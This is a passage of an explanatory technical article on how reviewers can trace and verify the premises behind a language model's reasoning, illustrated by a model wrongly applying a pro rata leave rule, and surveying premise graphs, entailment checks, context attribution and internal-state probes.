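The method also raises more false alarms. On correct solutions to competition problems, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 96% to 78%, so it wrongly flagged about a fifth of the steps. Better premise lists would not help much, since the larger models' overall accuracy was usually about the same when they received o1-preview's lists instead of their own. This suggests that judging the steps is harder than listing their premises.

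You and colleagues deal with inherited errors by removing doubtful statements before they can affect later judgements. A model estimates the probability that the statements kept so far entail the next step, and the step joins them with that probability. The procedure runs many times, and the score of step k is the average

τₖ = (1/N) · Σᵢ E(Cᵢ, sₖ),

where Cᵢ is the set of statements kept in run i and E is the estimated probability that they entail sₖ. In Maria's case, a good estimator would give the pro rata rule a low probability because nothing in the policy entails it. The rule would then be absent from most runs, and "her limit is three days" would get a low score too.

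To test this, You and colleagues built chains of abstract rules and removed one rule that the reasoning went on to use, so that the missing rule closely resembled a hallucinated premise. With GPT-4o-mini as the estimator, their method scored at least 89% on a combined measure of precision and recall for chains of up to 50 steps, while other methods fell to between 30% and 40%. On two sets of more natural reasoning, however, it did about as well as the best alternative (70.8% against 69.9%, and 64.0% against 64.3%). You and colleagues attribute this to the natural examples having fewer inherited errors, not all of which are labeled.

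Researchers label inherited errors in different ways. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, counts a step as correct if it merely restates an earlier error, and as incorrect if it uses the error to reach a further conclusion. The incorrect step usually receives the same error type as the original mistake. This convention is useful for tracing premises because it would classify Maria's three-day limit as the result of a hallucinated rule, not as faulty arithmetic.

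The first step that a checker rejects may also come after the one that caused the error. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore check whether each step follows from what came before and whether the next step can build on it. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, they examine that part more closely, then compare earlier steps as possible origins of the error. A reviewer can do something similar by hand, starting from the first step that looks wrong and working back through its premises.

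### Premises without a node

All these methods link only written statements. Mukherjee and colleagues' instructions allow a premise to come only from the question, general mathematical principles or an earlier step. Suppose the model had left out S3 and written, "She works three days a week, so her limit is three days." S4 would then link to the three-day week, the five-day week and the five-day limit. All of these have good sources, but the rule that caused the error would have no node.

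A strict checker would still notice that S4 doesn't follow from its listed premises, though a lenient one might supply the pro rata rule automatically, as the model did. Even the strict checker would learn only that a premise is missing. The pro rata rule would fill the gap, but so would a rule that nobody may carry over more than one of their own working weeks, which for Maria is also three days. *VeriCoT* uses a solver to help search for such missing premises, but a premise that makes a step follow isn't necessarily the one the model used.

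Even the written statements affect one another in ways that the links do not capture. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured this by comparing a model's word predictions in three situations. For each step, the model saw all the earlier steps, only the linked premises, or no earlier steps. If D₁ is the difference between the first two sets of predictions and D₂ the difference between the last two, then

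D₁ / (D₁ + D₂)

is the share of the model's dependence on earlier steps that lies outside the links. For Qwen3-30B this was about 18% on mathematics problems and 26% on questions that require combining several facts. Some of it may come from wording and notation, which affect predictions without being premises. Poor links are a less likely explanation, at least in mathematics, since three recent models that extracted graphs from the same solutions agreed closely (0.92 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

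Liu and colleagues also gave the model its own earlier answer, with a note that an expert considered it correct, and told it not to acknowledge this premise. On mathematics problems, the share for the final answer rose from 3.1% to 5.0%, while the share for the whole solution did not rise. A hidden premise can therefore leave a measurable trace on average, but the trace is too faint for a reviewer to identify the premise.

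### How finely to split

Steps can be too large or too small. You et al. point out that their method can't find an error inside a step, and the same goes for premises. A reviewer therefore has to split a sentence that combines Maria's length of service with the three-day limit.

Very small steps also create problems, because somebody has to find links for all of them and many contain nothing to check. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Graph of Verification* that extracting individual premises is unreliable in loosely structured prose, so they check such text a paragraph at a time, using all the paragraphs that have already passed as context. For formal calculations, they check each statement against its direct premises. Checking by paragraph is less likely to miss a link, but it makes a premise graph much less useful, since a flagged paragraph may contain five premises from five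 different places.

Two newer methods suggest a compromise. Wang and colleagues begin with larger blocks and split them further only where the checks in the two directions disagree. *CoTJudger* (2026) starts from an automatic split and uses a model to decide which pieces to merge or divide. The model outputs mainly piece numbers instead of rewriting the reasoning, which reduces the risk of new errors. This matters for tracing because a paraphrased step may no longer contain the premise in its original form. For a case like Maria's, a sensible rule is to split wherever one part of a sentence could be supported and another part invented.

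### From mathematics to law and medicine

Most of the evidence on premise graphs comes from mathematics, where a few earlier steps are usually enough to show whether the next one is correct. The general principles of mathematics are also uncontroversial. Mukherjee and colleagues instructed o1-preview to put these principles in the same node as the question, called "Step 0". Doing this with a leave policy would be a serious mistake, because a model could put the pro rata rule in that node as a general principle of employment, and the rule would then look as well founded as the policy.

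Given facts and reasoning steps are easy to keep apart. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), a model receives the given facts as a numbered list, separate from the reasoning steps. For each step, the model lists the facts and earlier steps it uses directly, with a confidence between 0 and 1 for each link. If there are none, it returns an empty list. A step with an empty list is a good place to start looking for hallucinated premises. Background knowledge would need a third list, as in the drawing above.

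The condition that no premise can be dropped is harder to transfer. Suppose an employee with six months of service asks to carry over eight days. The short service and the five-day limit are each sufficient reason to refuse, but a minimal premise set includes only one of them. If that one turned out to be wrong, a reviewer relying on the graph might reverse a refusal that was correct for the other reason. In medicine, several findings may each make a diagnosis more likely without any set of them proving it. The probabilities that You and colleagues use suit this better than a yes or no, although someone would have to show that they are accurate for medical reasoning.

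There is some evidence that these methods lose accuracy outside abstract rules and calculations. The method from You and colleagues scored 63% with GPT-4o-mini on recipes with an ingredient removed, compared with 90% on the abstract chains. Wang and colleagues, however, report improvements over other methods on medical reasoning. Nobody has yet shown that a premise graph helps a reviewer find the faulty premise in a legal argument.

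### A tool for exploring premise graphs

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, an interactive tool for inspecting a model's written reasoning. The tool splits the reasoning into sentences, sets aside those with nothing to check, and finds premises with Mukherjee and colleagues' all-at-once method. It then searches the web for evidence on factual claims and uses a solver to check whether steps follow from their premises.

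The user sees the steps along a line, with red arcs from each error to the later steps it affects. An outline of the reasoning appears below, and clicking a flagged step shows its premises or the evidence against it. A step that passes its own check but depends on an error is green with a red outline.

One user examined a model's answer to a question about the New York Yankees baseball team in 1977. He followed the links back from the answer to a statistic that the model had introduced with phrases such as "but I'm not sure". In later steps, the model treated the figure as established, although it had found no new evidence for it. Someone simply reading through a long text could easily notice only the confident version.

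Chen and colleagues tested the error detection on 13 pieces of reasoning containing 1,171 checkable sentences labelled by annotators. The tool found 80% of the errors on average, compared with 66% for GPT-5 given a simple instruction to judge each sentence. But its precision was 31%, compared with 43% for GPT-5, so roughly two out of three of its flags were false alarms. About 44% of the false alarms were inherited from earlier steps. In one case, the tool rejected a true statement about sums of consecutive integers because a web search had returned a similar but different claim, and it then flagged 18 consecutive steps. The links between steps make such errors quicker to clear, because the user can go back and check the first step.

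The web search is a bigger weakness for tracing premises to a source text, because it checks whether a claim is true, not whether the text supports it. In Maria's case, the tool might well accept the pro rata rule.

Sixteen people tried the tool on two examples and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. They rated the clarity of its error arcs lower, at 5.44, and one said that when many lines crossed, they couldn't tell which steps were connected. Some said they still had to think hard to work out why a step was wrong. The study had no comparison group, so although people liked the tool, it is unclear whether it helped them find more errors.

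Many users could not give such a tool the full reasoning. According to Chen and colleagues, in March 2026 the chat interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only a summary, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the whole text. ReasonDiag can build a graph from a sufficiently detailed summary, but the graph will have no node for a premise that the summary leaves out, even if the model wrote that premise in its full reasoning.

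## Checking whether the text supports a premise

Once the premises are listed, someone has to compare each one with the source text. A person can do this by eye for a two-line policy. For a 200-page handbook or hundreds of premises, people usually have a model do most of the searching and judging, and the reviewer then has to deal with the model's mistakes.

### From a premise to a verdict

Suppose the model that refused Maria her four days wrote, "As she's part-time, this comes down pro rata to three." A checker can't compare that with a policy without knowing what "she" and "this" refer to, so the first step is to rewrite it as a self-contained premise, "Maria works part-time, so the company reduces her carry-over limit pro rata from five days to three." The second step is to split that sentence into single claims. For each claim, the checker then looks for the passage most likely to settle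 it and judges whether the text supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it.

| Claim | Closest passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Maria works part-time | She works three days a week | Supported |
| The company reduces part-timers' carry-over limits pro rata | She works three days a week | Not addressed |
| Maria may carry over at most three days | Staff with at least one year of service may carry over up to five days | Contradicted |

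The words "pro rata" don't appear in the text, so a search by meaning returns the closest match, the clause about Maria's working days. That clause is on the right subject, and the model very likely used it, but a reader couldn't learn from it how the company treats part-timers.

The last step is to combine the verdicts. If the sentence breaks down into claims h₁, …, hₙ, then

- the text supports the sentence if it entails every hᵢ;
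- the text contradicts the sentence if it contradicts at least one hᵢ;
- otherwise, the text does not settle the sentence.

Maria's sentence therefore comes out as contradicted, although one of its three claims is fine. Keeping the separate verdicts helps because they call for different responses. A reviewer can strike out a contradicted claim but should ask the policy's owner about one that the text doesn't address. If the owner confirmed a pro rata rule, the third verdict would change.

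In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) had a model do the splitting, searching, judging and combining in a single run, and compared this with asking the same model directly whether a source supported a claim. All the claims came from model-written text, including answers to questions and summaries of conversations. The procedure raised the accuracy of four reasoning models by 3.76 percentage points on average. o4-mini rose from 73.2% to 80.2% on one set of claims, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 85.8% to 84.0% on another. Four models without reasoning training gained about half as much on average, and all four got worse at judging the conversation summaries.

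The gain came from the steps added after splitting. Eliav and colleagues added the parts of the procedure one at a time and averaged accuracy across eight models. Accuracy was 74.1% with no procedure and 73.3% with splitting alone. It rose to 75.0% when the models also had to distinguish contradicted claims from ones the source didn't address, and to 76.4% when they also had to find evidence for each verdict.

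Two of the researchers also read the reasoning of two models on 40 claims. With the procedure, the models identified the right passage (or correctly found none) for 97% to 98% of the smaller claims, up from about 70% without it. Some of that rise came from the models writing down evidence they had previously left out, since the measure counts a missing passage as a wrong one. But their verdicts on these claims improved too, from 85% to 90% correct for one model and from 90% to 99% for the other. This is a good reason for reviewers to require a passage for every verdict, which also makes the verdict much quicker to check.

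### Walking back through a chain of texts

The procedure so far compares a premise directly with the source. If a system has summarised its documents several times, that comparison can show that the premise lacks support, but not which step introduced it. Metropolitansky and Larson's method, VeriTrail, works backwards from the final output to find that step.

Imagine that a company has one model summarise each chapter of its handbook, another merge the summaries into a staff guide, and a third answer questions from the guide. The answer to a question includes the claim that part-timers may carry over fewer days. VeriTrail would check it like this:

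1. It compares the claim with the staff guide, the text from which the last model worked. The guide contains a sentence to that effect, so the interim verdict is "fully supported".
2. It moves to the chapter summaries behind the guide. None of them mentions a lower limit, so the verdict becomes "not fully supported".
3. It moves to the chapters themselves and finds nothing there either, which makes the verdict final.

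The last text to support the claim was the staff guide, so the model probably introduced the claim when it wrote the guide. If the guide had not supported it either, the method would have traced the claim to the final answer.

At each stop, a model picks out relevant sentences by number, and a program discards any number that doesn't match a sentence, so the model can't invent a quotation. After a "fully supported" verdict, the search goes back only from the texts that provided evidence. After a "not fully supported" verdict, it goes back from all the texts just checked, in case the model overlooked something. The user decides how many "not fully supported" verdicts in a row end the search.

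That setting makes a big difference. Metropolitansky and Larson tested the method on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. The table shows the share of unsupported claims each method caught and the share of its flags that were correct.

| Method | Books: caught | Books: flags correct | News: caught | News: flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
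| VeriTrail, stopping after one negative verdict | 86.5% | 44.1% | 89.8% | 55.1% |
| VeriTrail, stopping after three in a row | 70.8% | 75.6% | 55.9% | 84.5% |
| Retrieving the 15 most similar passages | 69.8% | 39.6% | 57.5% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini with as much of the source as fits | 17.7% | 68.0% | 29.1% | 60.7% |

The first setting is better if a person will review every flag, because false alarms only waste the reviewer's time. The second suits a system that deletes flagged claims automatically. Giving a model the whole book and asking for a verdict was by far the worst way to find unsupported claims, at least with GPT-4.1 Mini.

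The method cost $0.90 to $2.12 per claim with GPT-4o, not far below the $1.65 to $2.41 for human annotation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cost $0.09 to $0.14 per claim and still did better than the alternatives.

In the book summaries, 47% of the unsupported claims that VeriTrail caught seemed to have entered when a model merged passage summaries into longer summaries. Another 32% seemed to have entered in the final summary, and 20% when a model first summarised the book's own text. This makes sense if models invent more when they have to connect pieces of text. Different versions of VeriTrail gave similar distributions, but the study didn't compare them with human judgements of where each error began, so they could all be wrong in the same way.

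### A passage small enough to read

Sometimes a reviewer has only a long document and an answer, with no list of premises. BLIP, the method that Lin and colleagues use to find a small passage that still produces the answer, can help here. If L(T, Q) is the model's answer to question Q given text T, the method looks for a part P of T such that

L(P, Q) ≈ L(T, Q), and L(P \ {s}, Q) ≉ L(T, Q) for every sentence s in P,

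where ≈ means that the answers are equivalent. The second condition means that removing any one sentence from P changes the answer.

To find P, the method divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance to the question and answer. It usually starts with the most relevant block and adds more until the model gives the original answer. It then deletes sentences from the selected blocks, first one, then two, then four, for as long as the answer stays the same. When a deletion changes the answer, it puts those sentences back and returns to deleting one at a time. It repeats this pass until it can't delete any single sentence without changing the answer.

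The method's reported accuracy of 100% is guaranteed by its design, because it only returns passages that reproduce the answer. It still improves on asking a model which lines it used, since the lines GPT-4o listed reproduced its answer only 74% of the time. On five sets of documents, BLIP's passages averaged between 3% and 11% of the text. Finding a passage took 4 to 10 seconds and cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as asking the original question.

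A passage that is enough for the model to produce an answer may not support that answer. When the question was what year a paper came out, for example, one passage was a reference to a different paper from the same year. Similarly, if the question asks for the average of the numbers from 1 to 5, the number 3 is enough by itself. Lin and colleagues therefore let users ask for several separate passages. Finding up to five raised the cost to about 1.8 times that of the original question.

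Eight people tried BLIP on police, legal, scientific and financial documents. They rated the usefulness of its passages at 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for passages found by an ordinary similarity search. They thought BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with about 21% for the search results. They were less satisfied with a passage that named a "reporting officer" as the officer involved but didn't make clear whether he had used force. When people had no passage, they searched by keyword and skimmed about 18 matches per question. The study was small, and it measured what people thought of the passages, not how many wrong answers people caught.

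In Maria's case, the method might cut the text down to the five-day limit and the three-day week. A reviewer who saw only those two facts could easily notice that nothing connects them.

### How the check goes wrong

A checker can wrongly reject a supported premise, which wastes a reviewer's time, or let an invented one through. Metropolitansky and Larson read 120 of VeriTrail's wrong verdicts and found that the second kind of error had two main causes. Sometimes the model mistook a related passage for a supporting one. A claim about a novel described Charlie as eager to reunite with "her husband Harry". The evidence showed only that she was eager to see Harry, but the model decided that this implied they were married. Other times the model overlooked part of the claim. For example, it accepted that NATO had supplied weapons to Ukraine based on evidence that NATO's member states had.

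It is easy to make the same mistake with the clause about Maria's working days. Rashkin and colleagues' test helps here, because "according to the policy, the company reduces part-timers' limits" sounds wrong when read next to the clause.

Checkers also reject premises that the text supports, often because the evidence is spread out. In one of VeriTrail's errors, the model found the line reporting a decline in Nike's clothing sales but missed the heading "North America" several lines above, so it rejected a correct claim about that region. Maria's 21 months of service are a similar case, because no single passage states that figure.

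In *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025), a model first decides whether a passage could settle a claim directly or whether the claim requires inference. If it requires inference, the model writes out numbered premises, shows which ones each conclusion uses, and then checks the steps. This method scored 74.6% on average over five sets of summaries and Wikipedia claims, counting supported and unsupported claims equally. Treating every claim as directly checkable lowered the score to 67.2%, and treating every claim as an inference lowered it to 72.6%. A specialised checker scored slightly higher, at 76.1%, but it gives only a verdict, so a reviewer can't see how it reached that verdict.

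But the inference route, like *VeriCoT*, could accept the pro rata rule, because the model may use "elementary knowledge" as a supporting fact without verifying it.

**Lost negations and exceptions.** Splitting a sentence works when it is a list of facts joined by "and". It can fail with words such as "unless", "except" and "only if", because the parts change meaning when separated. Suppose a model invents the premise that part-timers may carry over leave only with a manager's approval. A careless split produces "part-timers may carry over leave", which the policy supports for anyone with a year's service, and the invented condition is never checked. Splitting can also make a correct premise look wrong. "Nobody may carry over leave except staff with a year's service" is a fair reading of the policy, but without the exception it contradicts the policy.

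It's hard to say how common this is. In the reasoning that Eliav and colleagues read, between 5% and 8% of the claims lost some content in splitting, but they counted any omission, whether an exception or a minor detail. Oomen and colleagues try to avoid the problem by splitting only into sentences or complete clauses. In their example, the claim that an airline flies only Airbus planes, apart from a discontinued air taxi service, is not split. A reviewer can also put the smaller claims back together and check whether they still mean the same as the original sentence.

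The model that checks a premise may make the same assumption that led the first model to invent it. VeriTrail's instructions forbid the checking model to use outside knowledge, but it still accepted a claim that NVIDIA works with other "tech giants". The articles mentioned Google's parent company and Oracle, and the model reasoned that Oracle is generally considered a tech giant, though the articles didn't describe either company that way.

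Here the assumption was harmless and probably true. But a judge that has seen thousands of pro rata rules could just as easily find that Maria's three-day week "implies" one. Switching to a different model may not help much, since it has probably read many of the same rules. It is safer to ask the judge for the exact sentence that states the rule and have a person read it.

People don't always agree on these verdicts either. Five annotators who judged the news claims reached an agreement of only 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.68 on claims where none of them reported doubt and 0.38 on the rest. So it is worth having reviewers mark the verdicts they are unsure of.

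### When the user supplies a false premise

A premise can pass all of these checks and still be false, because the source text includes whatever the user typed. Suppose Maria joined in March 2025, but the user wrote 2024 by mistake. The premise that she joined in March 2024 traces to the question. The model correctly counts 21 months, applies the policy and answers yes, but Maria has only nine months of service and doesn't qualify.

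To catch a false premise in a question, the checker has to compare the question with something outside it. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this before the model answers. The system first turns the question into a simple logical form. For example, "Was *The Return of the King* nominated for the Academy Award for Best Director?" becomes a relation, "nominated", between a film and an award. The system then searches a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as pairs of things and the relation between them, and a model judges whether the question conflicts with the search results. If it does, the system adds a note to the question warning of a false premise.

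Qin and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on questions about films and other arts. When asked directly, it recognised 44% of the false premises and wrongly flagged 27% of the sound questions. With the best search method and the question in logical form, it recognised 94% and wrongly flagged 1%. With the same search and the question in its original wording, it recognised 89% and wrongly flagged 13%.

The effect on the final answers was smaller. The warning raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 83.8% to 92.4%, but a general warning with every question that it *might* contain a false premise worked just as well. Five other models gained between one and three points from the specific warning. The general warning made some of them less accurate. Qwen2.5 fell from 92.4% to 86.7% with the general warning but rose to 95.2% with the specific one.

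These were yes-or-no questions, such as whether Hercules is in the cast of *The Return of the King*. Someone who asks that isn't really assuming anything, and the correct answer is no. A false premise is harder to notice when the person asking takes it for granted. Qin and colleagues open with the example of a person who asks whether penicillin is safe for treating a shellfish allergy. That person is asking about safety, but assumes that penicillin treats allergies.

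The method also depends on a reference that contains the relevant fact. No public database records when Maria joined the company, so checking her start date would require her personnel file.

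## Finding out whether the text or the model's memory produced a premise

Maria lost four days of leave because the model applied a pro rata rule that nothing in the policy supports. That lack of support doesn't explain why the model used the rule, and the right repair depends on the reason. If the words "three days a week" prompted the rule, adding a line about part-time staff to the policy may be enough to stop it. If the model reduces everybody's leave, something other than those words is the cause.

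A premise's origin can matter even when the premise is correct. A model may produce the five-day limit from the policy it was given, or from memory because five days is a common limit. Nobody will notice the difference until the company raises the limit to eight days, when only a model that uses the policy will get it right.

### Deleting parts of the text

The most direct test is to delete part of the source text and see whether the model still produces the premise. Language models write by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text, so anyone who can read those probabilities can calculate how likely a model was to write a particular sentence. Let p(r | T) be the probability of the premise r given the source text T. The leave-one-out score of a passage s is

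score(s) = log p(r | T) − log p(r | T \ {s}),

where T \ {s} is the text without s and log is the natural logarithm. A score of 0 means that deleting the passage made no difference, and a score of 0.69 means that it halved the probability. If the score is negative, the deletion made the premise more likely.

Here is how this might look for the pro rata premise, with invented numbers:

| Text the model receives | Probability of the pro rata premise | Leave-one-out score of the deleted part |
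|---|---|---|
| Everything | 62.2% | |
| Everything except the five-day limit | 37.8% | 0.5 |
| Everything except Maria's start date | 62.2% | 0 |
| Everything except "works three days a week" | 1.1% | 4.0 |

The clause about Maria's working days has by far the highest score, so it influenced the premise without supporting it.

Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the model for every passage, which is slow for a long document. It also misses facts that the text states twice. If Maria's question and an attached contract both mention her three-day week, deleting one mention leaves the other, so both get a score near zero.

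ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, deals with both problems by deleting many passages at once, at random. It records the probability p of the statement after each random deletion and fits a linear model to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d.

Here vᵢ is 1 if passage i was present and 0 if it was missing, and the weight wᵢ is the passage's score. The left side is the log-odds of the statement, which suits a sum because log-odds can take any value, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

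The invented numbers above fit this formula with b = −5.5 and weights of 1 for the five-day limit, 0 for the start date and 5 for the working days. With all three present, the log-odds are −5.5 + 1 + 0 + 5 = 0.5, a probability of 62.2%. If both the limit and the working days are missing, the formula predicts log-odds of −5.5, a probability of 0.4%. When a text states a fact twice, some of the random deletions remove both copies, so each copy gets part of the weight.

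Usually only a few sentences matter to any one statement, so the fitting procedure favours solutions in which most weights are zero, which reduces the number of runs needed. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed 32 random deletions for a text of 98 sentences, where leave-one-out would have needed 98. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of their separate effects. A linear model works well in such cases, but it would do worse if two clauses triggered a premise only in combination.

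These scores are more useful alongside a check of whether the most influential passages support the statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected a statement to be less reliable if they did not, and found that a model became much better at verifying its own statements when it could see those passages. The passages that most influenced the pro rata premise, for example, do not support it.

Someone who can't see the probabilities can approximate the test by asking the question 20 times with the clause and 20 times without it, and counting how often the rule appears. But it helps to check how a deletion affects the rest of the text. Without the sentence on carrying over leave, Maria's question has no policy to apply, and the model may produce quite different premises to fill that gap.

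### When the model already knows what the passage says

Suppose the company's handbook did contain a pro rata rule. A model that invents such a rule when the handbook has none would probably also apply one if someone deleted the rule from the handbook. The deletion would change very little, so the passage would score near zero even though it fully supports the premise. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that its content was already in the model's memory.

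*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of documentation for pandas, a programming library. A passage correctly states that a certain command works in version 1, and the model uses that fact in its answer. If the model also learned the fact in training, the passage gets a low attribution score.

To measure the problem, Trinh and colleagues had to control what was in the models' memory, so they fine-tuned (further trained) three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They compared each model before and after fine-tuning. Each of their 1,987 multiple-choice test questions comes with three relevant passages from the fine-tuning texts and three from texts the models were not trained on.

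They tested ContextCite and three other methods. AttriBoT is a cheaper approximation of leave-one-out, TracLLM adapts the same idea to long texts, and TokenShapley compares the model's internal states. First, they checked how well each method picked out the passages that the original model needed. If Acc is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and "top" means the k passages with the highest scores, then

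sufficiency = (Acc(top only) − Acc(no passages)) / (Acc(all) − Acc(no passages)),

necessity = (Acc(all) − Acc(all except top)) / (Acc(all) − Acc(no passages)).

Sufficiency is the share of the benefit of having all six passages that the top-ranked passages provide by themselves, and necessity is the share lost without them. With Qwen3 32B, the largest model, the three passages that TracLLM ranked highest had a sufficiency of 1.00 but a necessity of 0.44. Those three provided the full benefit by themselves, but the other three still provided more than half of it without them. The single passage that ContextCite ranked highest had a necessity of only 0.07.

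Trinh and colleagues then compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning. They used a measure of agreement that gives most weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for identical rankings. For Llama 3 8B, agreement was 0.36 for AttriBoT and TracLLM, 0.42 for ContextCite and 0.43 for TokenShapley. Across all three models, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.3, so some of these rankings agreed only slightly more than would be expected by chance.

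Trinh and colleagues treat this as a failure, because a passage that contributes to an answer should still count when the model has also learned its contents in training. This is disputable, since a model that has learned what a passage says may depend on the passage less, and a measure of influence ought to reflect that. Either way, the result is hard for a reviewer to interpret, because the same passage can rank first or fourth depending on what the model learned in training, which the reviewer usually cannot know.

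In the last test, Trinh and colleagues adapted the four methods to label a passage as either a contribution from the text or something the model already had in memory. They reasoned that if deleting a relevant passage has little effect, the model probably has its content in memory. Guessing would get half of the labels right, and the best result was 0.52, from TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B.

This was a severe test because it used only questions that a model got wrong before fine-tuning but answered correctly afterwards without any passages. Since the model could answer these questions unaided, deleting a passage of either kind might make little difference. The labels also record only which collection a passage came from, and nobody knows which passages the model used. Still, a reviewer who suspects that a model knows the subject is in much the same position.

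The usual evaluations would not have revealed the problem, because they also work by deletion. On a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, ContextCite's scores for Llama 3 8B predicted the effects of random deletions with a rank correlation of 0.97.

A useful comparison is to run the model without any of the source text. If the premise disappears, the model relied on something in the text to produce it. If the premise still appears, the model's memory is enough to produce it, although the model may still have used the text when it was present.

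A reviewer can also edit the passage instead of deleting it. If the handbook had a pro rata rule, the reviewer could change it to say that all part-timers may carry over two days, and see whether Maria's limit changes from three to two. Brink and colleagues object to this kind of test because the edit creates a conflict between text and memory. The test then measures how the model resolves that conflict, and the model may behave differently when the two agree. But a company that wants to know whether its chatbot will follow the next version of the policy needs to know how the model behaves when they conflict.

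### Reading the model's internal states

Brink and colleagues use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from a model's hidden states whether a word came from the text or from memory. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that each layer of the model produces for every piece of text as the model writes.

A probe needs training examples with known answers, which means examples where only one source was available. Brink and colleagues made them from Wikipedia passages in four steps:

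1. They selected names in each passage, such as people or places, and used three differently worded prompts to test whether the model could supply each name without the passage.
2. If the model succeeded even once, they deleted every mention of the name from the passage, so that the model could only get it from memory.
3. If it failed all three times, they left the name in and deleted a different one. The model then had to take the name from the text, and a probe could not tell the two kinds of example apart just by noticing a deletion.
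4. They added an unfinished sentence that called for the name, and recorded the hidden states while the model completed it.

This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The main probe takes a weighted average of the hidden states h₁, …, h_L from the model's L layers and turns it into a probability:

h̄ = Σ αₗhₗ, P(memory) = σ(w · h̄ + b).

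The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and training sets α, w and b.

Brink and colleagues report macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and counts both sources equally. The main probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 on the first piece of text the model generated, and 0.94 to 0.96 on the last piece of the name. A small neural network did slightly better, reaching 0.96. On two outside collections of questions, one answerable only from a passage and one only from memory, the main probe was right at least 92% of the time.

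A probe can get a high score for the wrong reasons. It might simply learn that famous names come from memory, or that the presence of a relevant passage means the answer came from the passage. Brink and colleagues ran several checks:

- Classifiers that saw only the wording of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68. The wording therefore contains some clues, but too few to explain the probe's results.
- When the model answered a question it knew, next to an irrelevant passage, the probe attributed 92% of the answers to memory. The mere presence of a passage did not mislead it.
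- When the irrelevant passage happened to contain the correct answer word for word, the main probe's score fell to 0.724. The neural network fell to 0.541, hardly better than guessing.
- When both the passage and memory could supply the answer, the probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the passage. It was therefore not just detecting whether the model knew the fact.

The last check covers the case where deletion fails. The probe's answer there may well be right, but there is no independent way to confirm it, because Brink and colleagues could label their training examples only by removing one of the sources.

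The method suits short factual answers. Brink and colleagues acknowledge that it struggles when an answer has no clear name to examine, and the pro rata rule has no such name. The rule also seems to have come from both sources, since a phrase in the question led the model to recall it from memory. A probe with two labels can output only one of them, even when a premise came from both sources or when the model made it up on the spot and neither label fits.

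Using a probe also requires the model's weights, because only someone who runs the model on their own computers can record its hidden states. For the leading commercial models, only the companies that built them can do this, though they could offer customers the probe's output as part of the service. Each model needs its own probe, and developers may have to make new training data and a new probe whenever they retrain the model.

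### Following influence through intermediate steps

When a model reasons in writing, it reads its own earlier sentences along with the source text. Suppose it has already written, "Maria is a part-timer." If a reviewer deletes "works three days a week" from the question but leaves the model's sentence, the model will be almost as likely to state the pro rata rule as before. The deleted clause influenced the rule through that sentence, so a test of direct influence misses the effect.

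Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, present a method called CAGE that adds up influence along all such paths. It first uses an existing method to measure how much every earlier sentence directly influenced each sentence that the model wrote. It then sets negative values to zero and scales the rest so that the influences on each sentence add up to 1. The results for Maria might look like this, again with invented numbers:

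| Sentence the model wrote | Five-day limit (policy) | "Works three days a week" (question) | "Maria is a part-timer" (model) | Pro rata rule (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria is a part-timer | 0 | 1 | | |
| Part-time entitlements are reduced pro rata | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | |
| Her limit is three days | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The clause about her working days had more total influence on the final limit than the policy did, although the policy's direct influence was three times as large (0.3 against 0.1). The clause also determined the sentence about part-timers, which led to the pro rata rule. The clause's total influence on the rule is 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9, so its total influence on the limit is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64. The policy's total influence on the limit is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36.

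If A is the table of direct influences written as a matrix, with a row and a column for every sentence, the totals are

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. A² contains the influence that passes through one intermediate sentence, A³ the influence that passes through two, and so on.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five ways of measuring direct influence and four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They inserted "Unrelated sentence." between the real sentences of mathematics problems and measured how many of the real sentences received roughly their fair share of influence. CAGE did better than direct influence alone in 17 of 20 comparisons, and the average gain was 40%. But the best combination still gave a fair share to only 64% of the real sentences, and such a distraction is easy to ignore.

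CAGE scales the influences on each sentence to add up to 1, so it always attributes a premise entirely to the source text and none of it to memory. This is a serious limitation when the question is whether a premise came from the text or from memory. CAGE can show that "works three days a week" mattered more than the policy, but a premise that came entirely from memory would still appear to come from the text.

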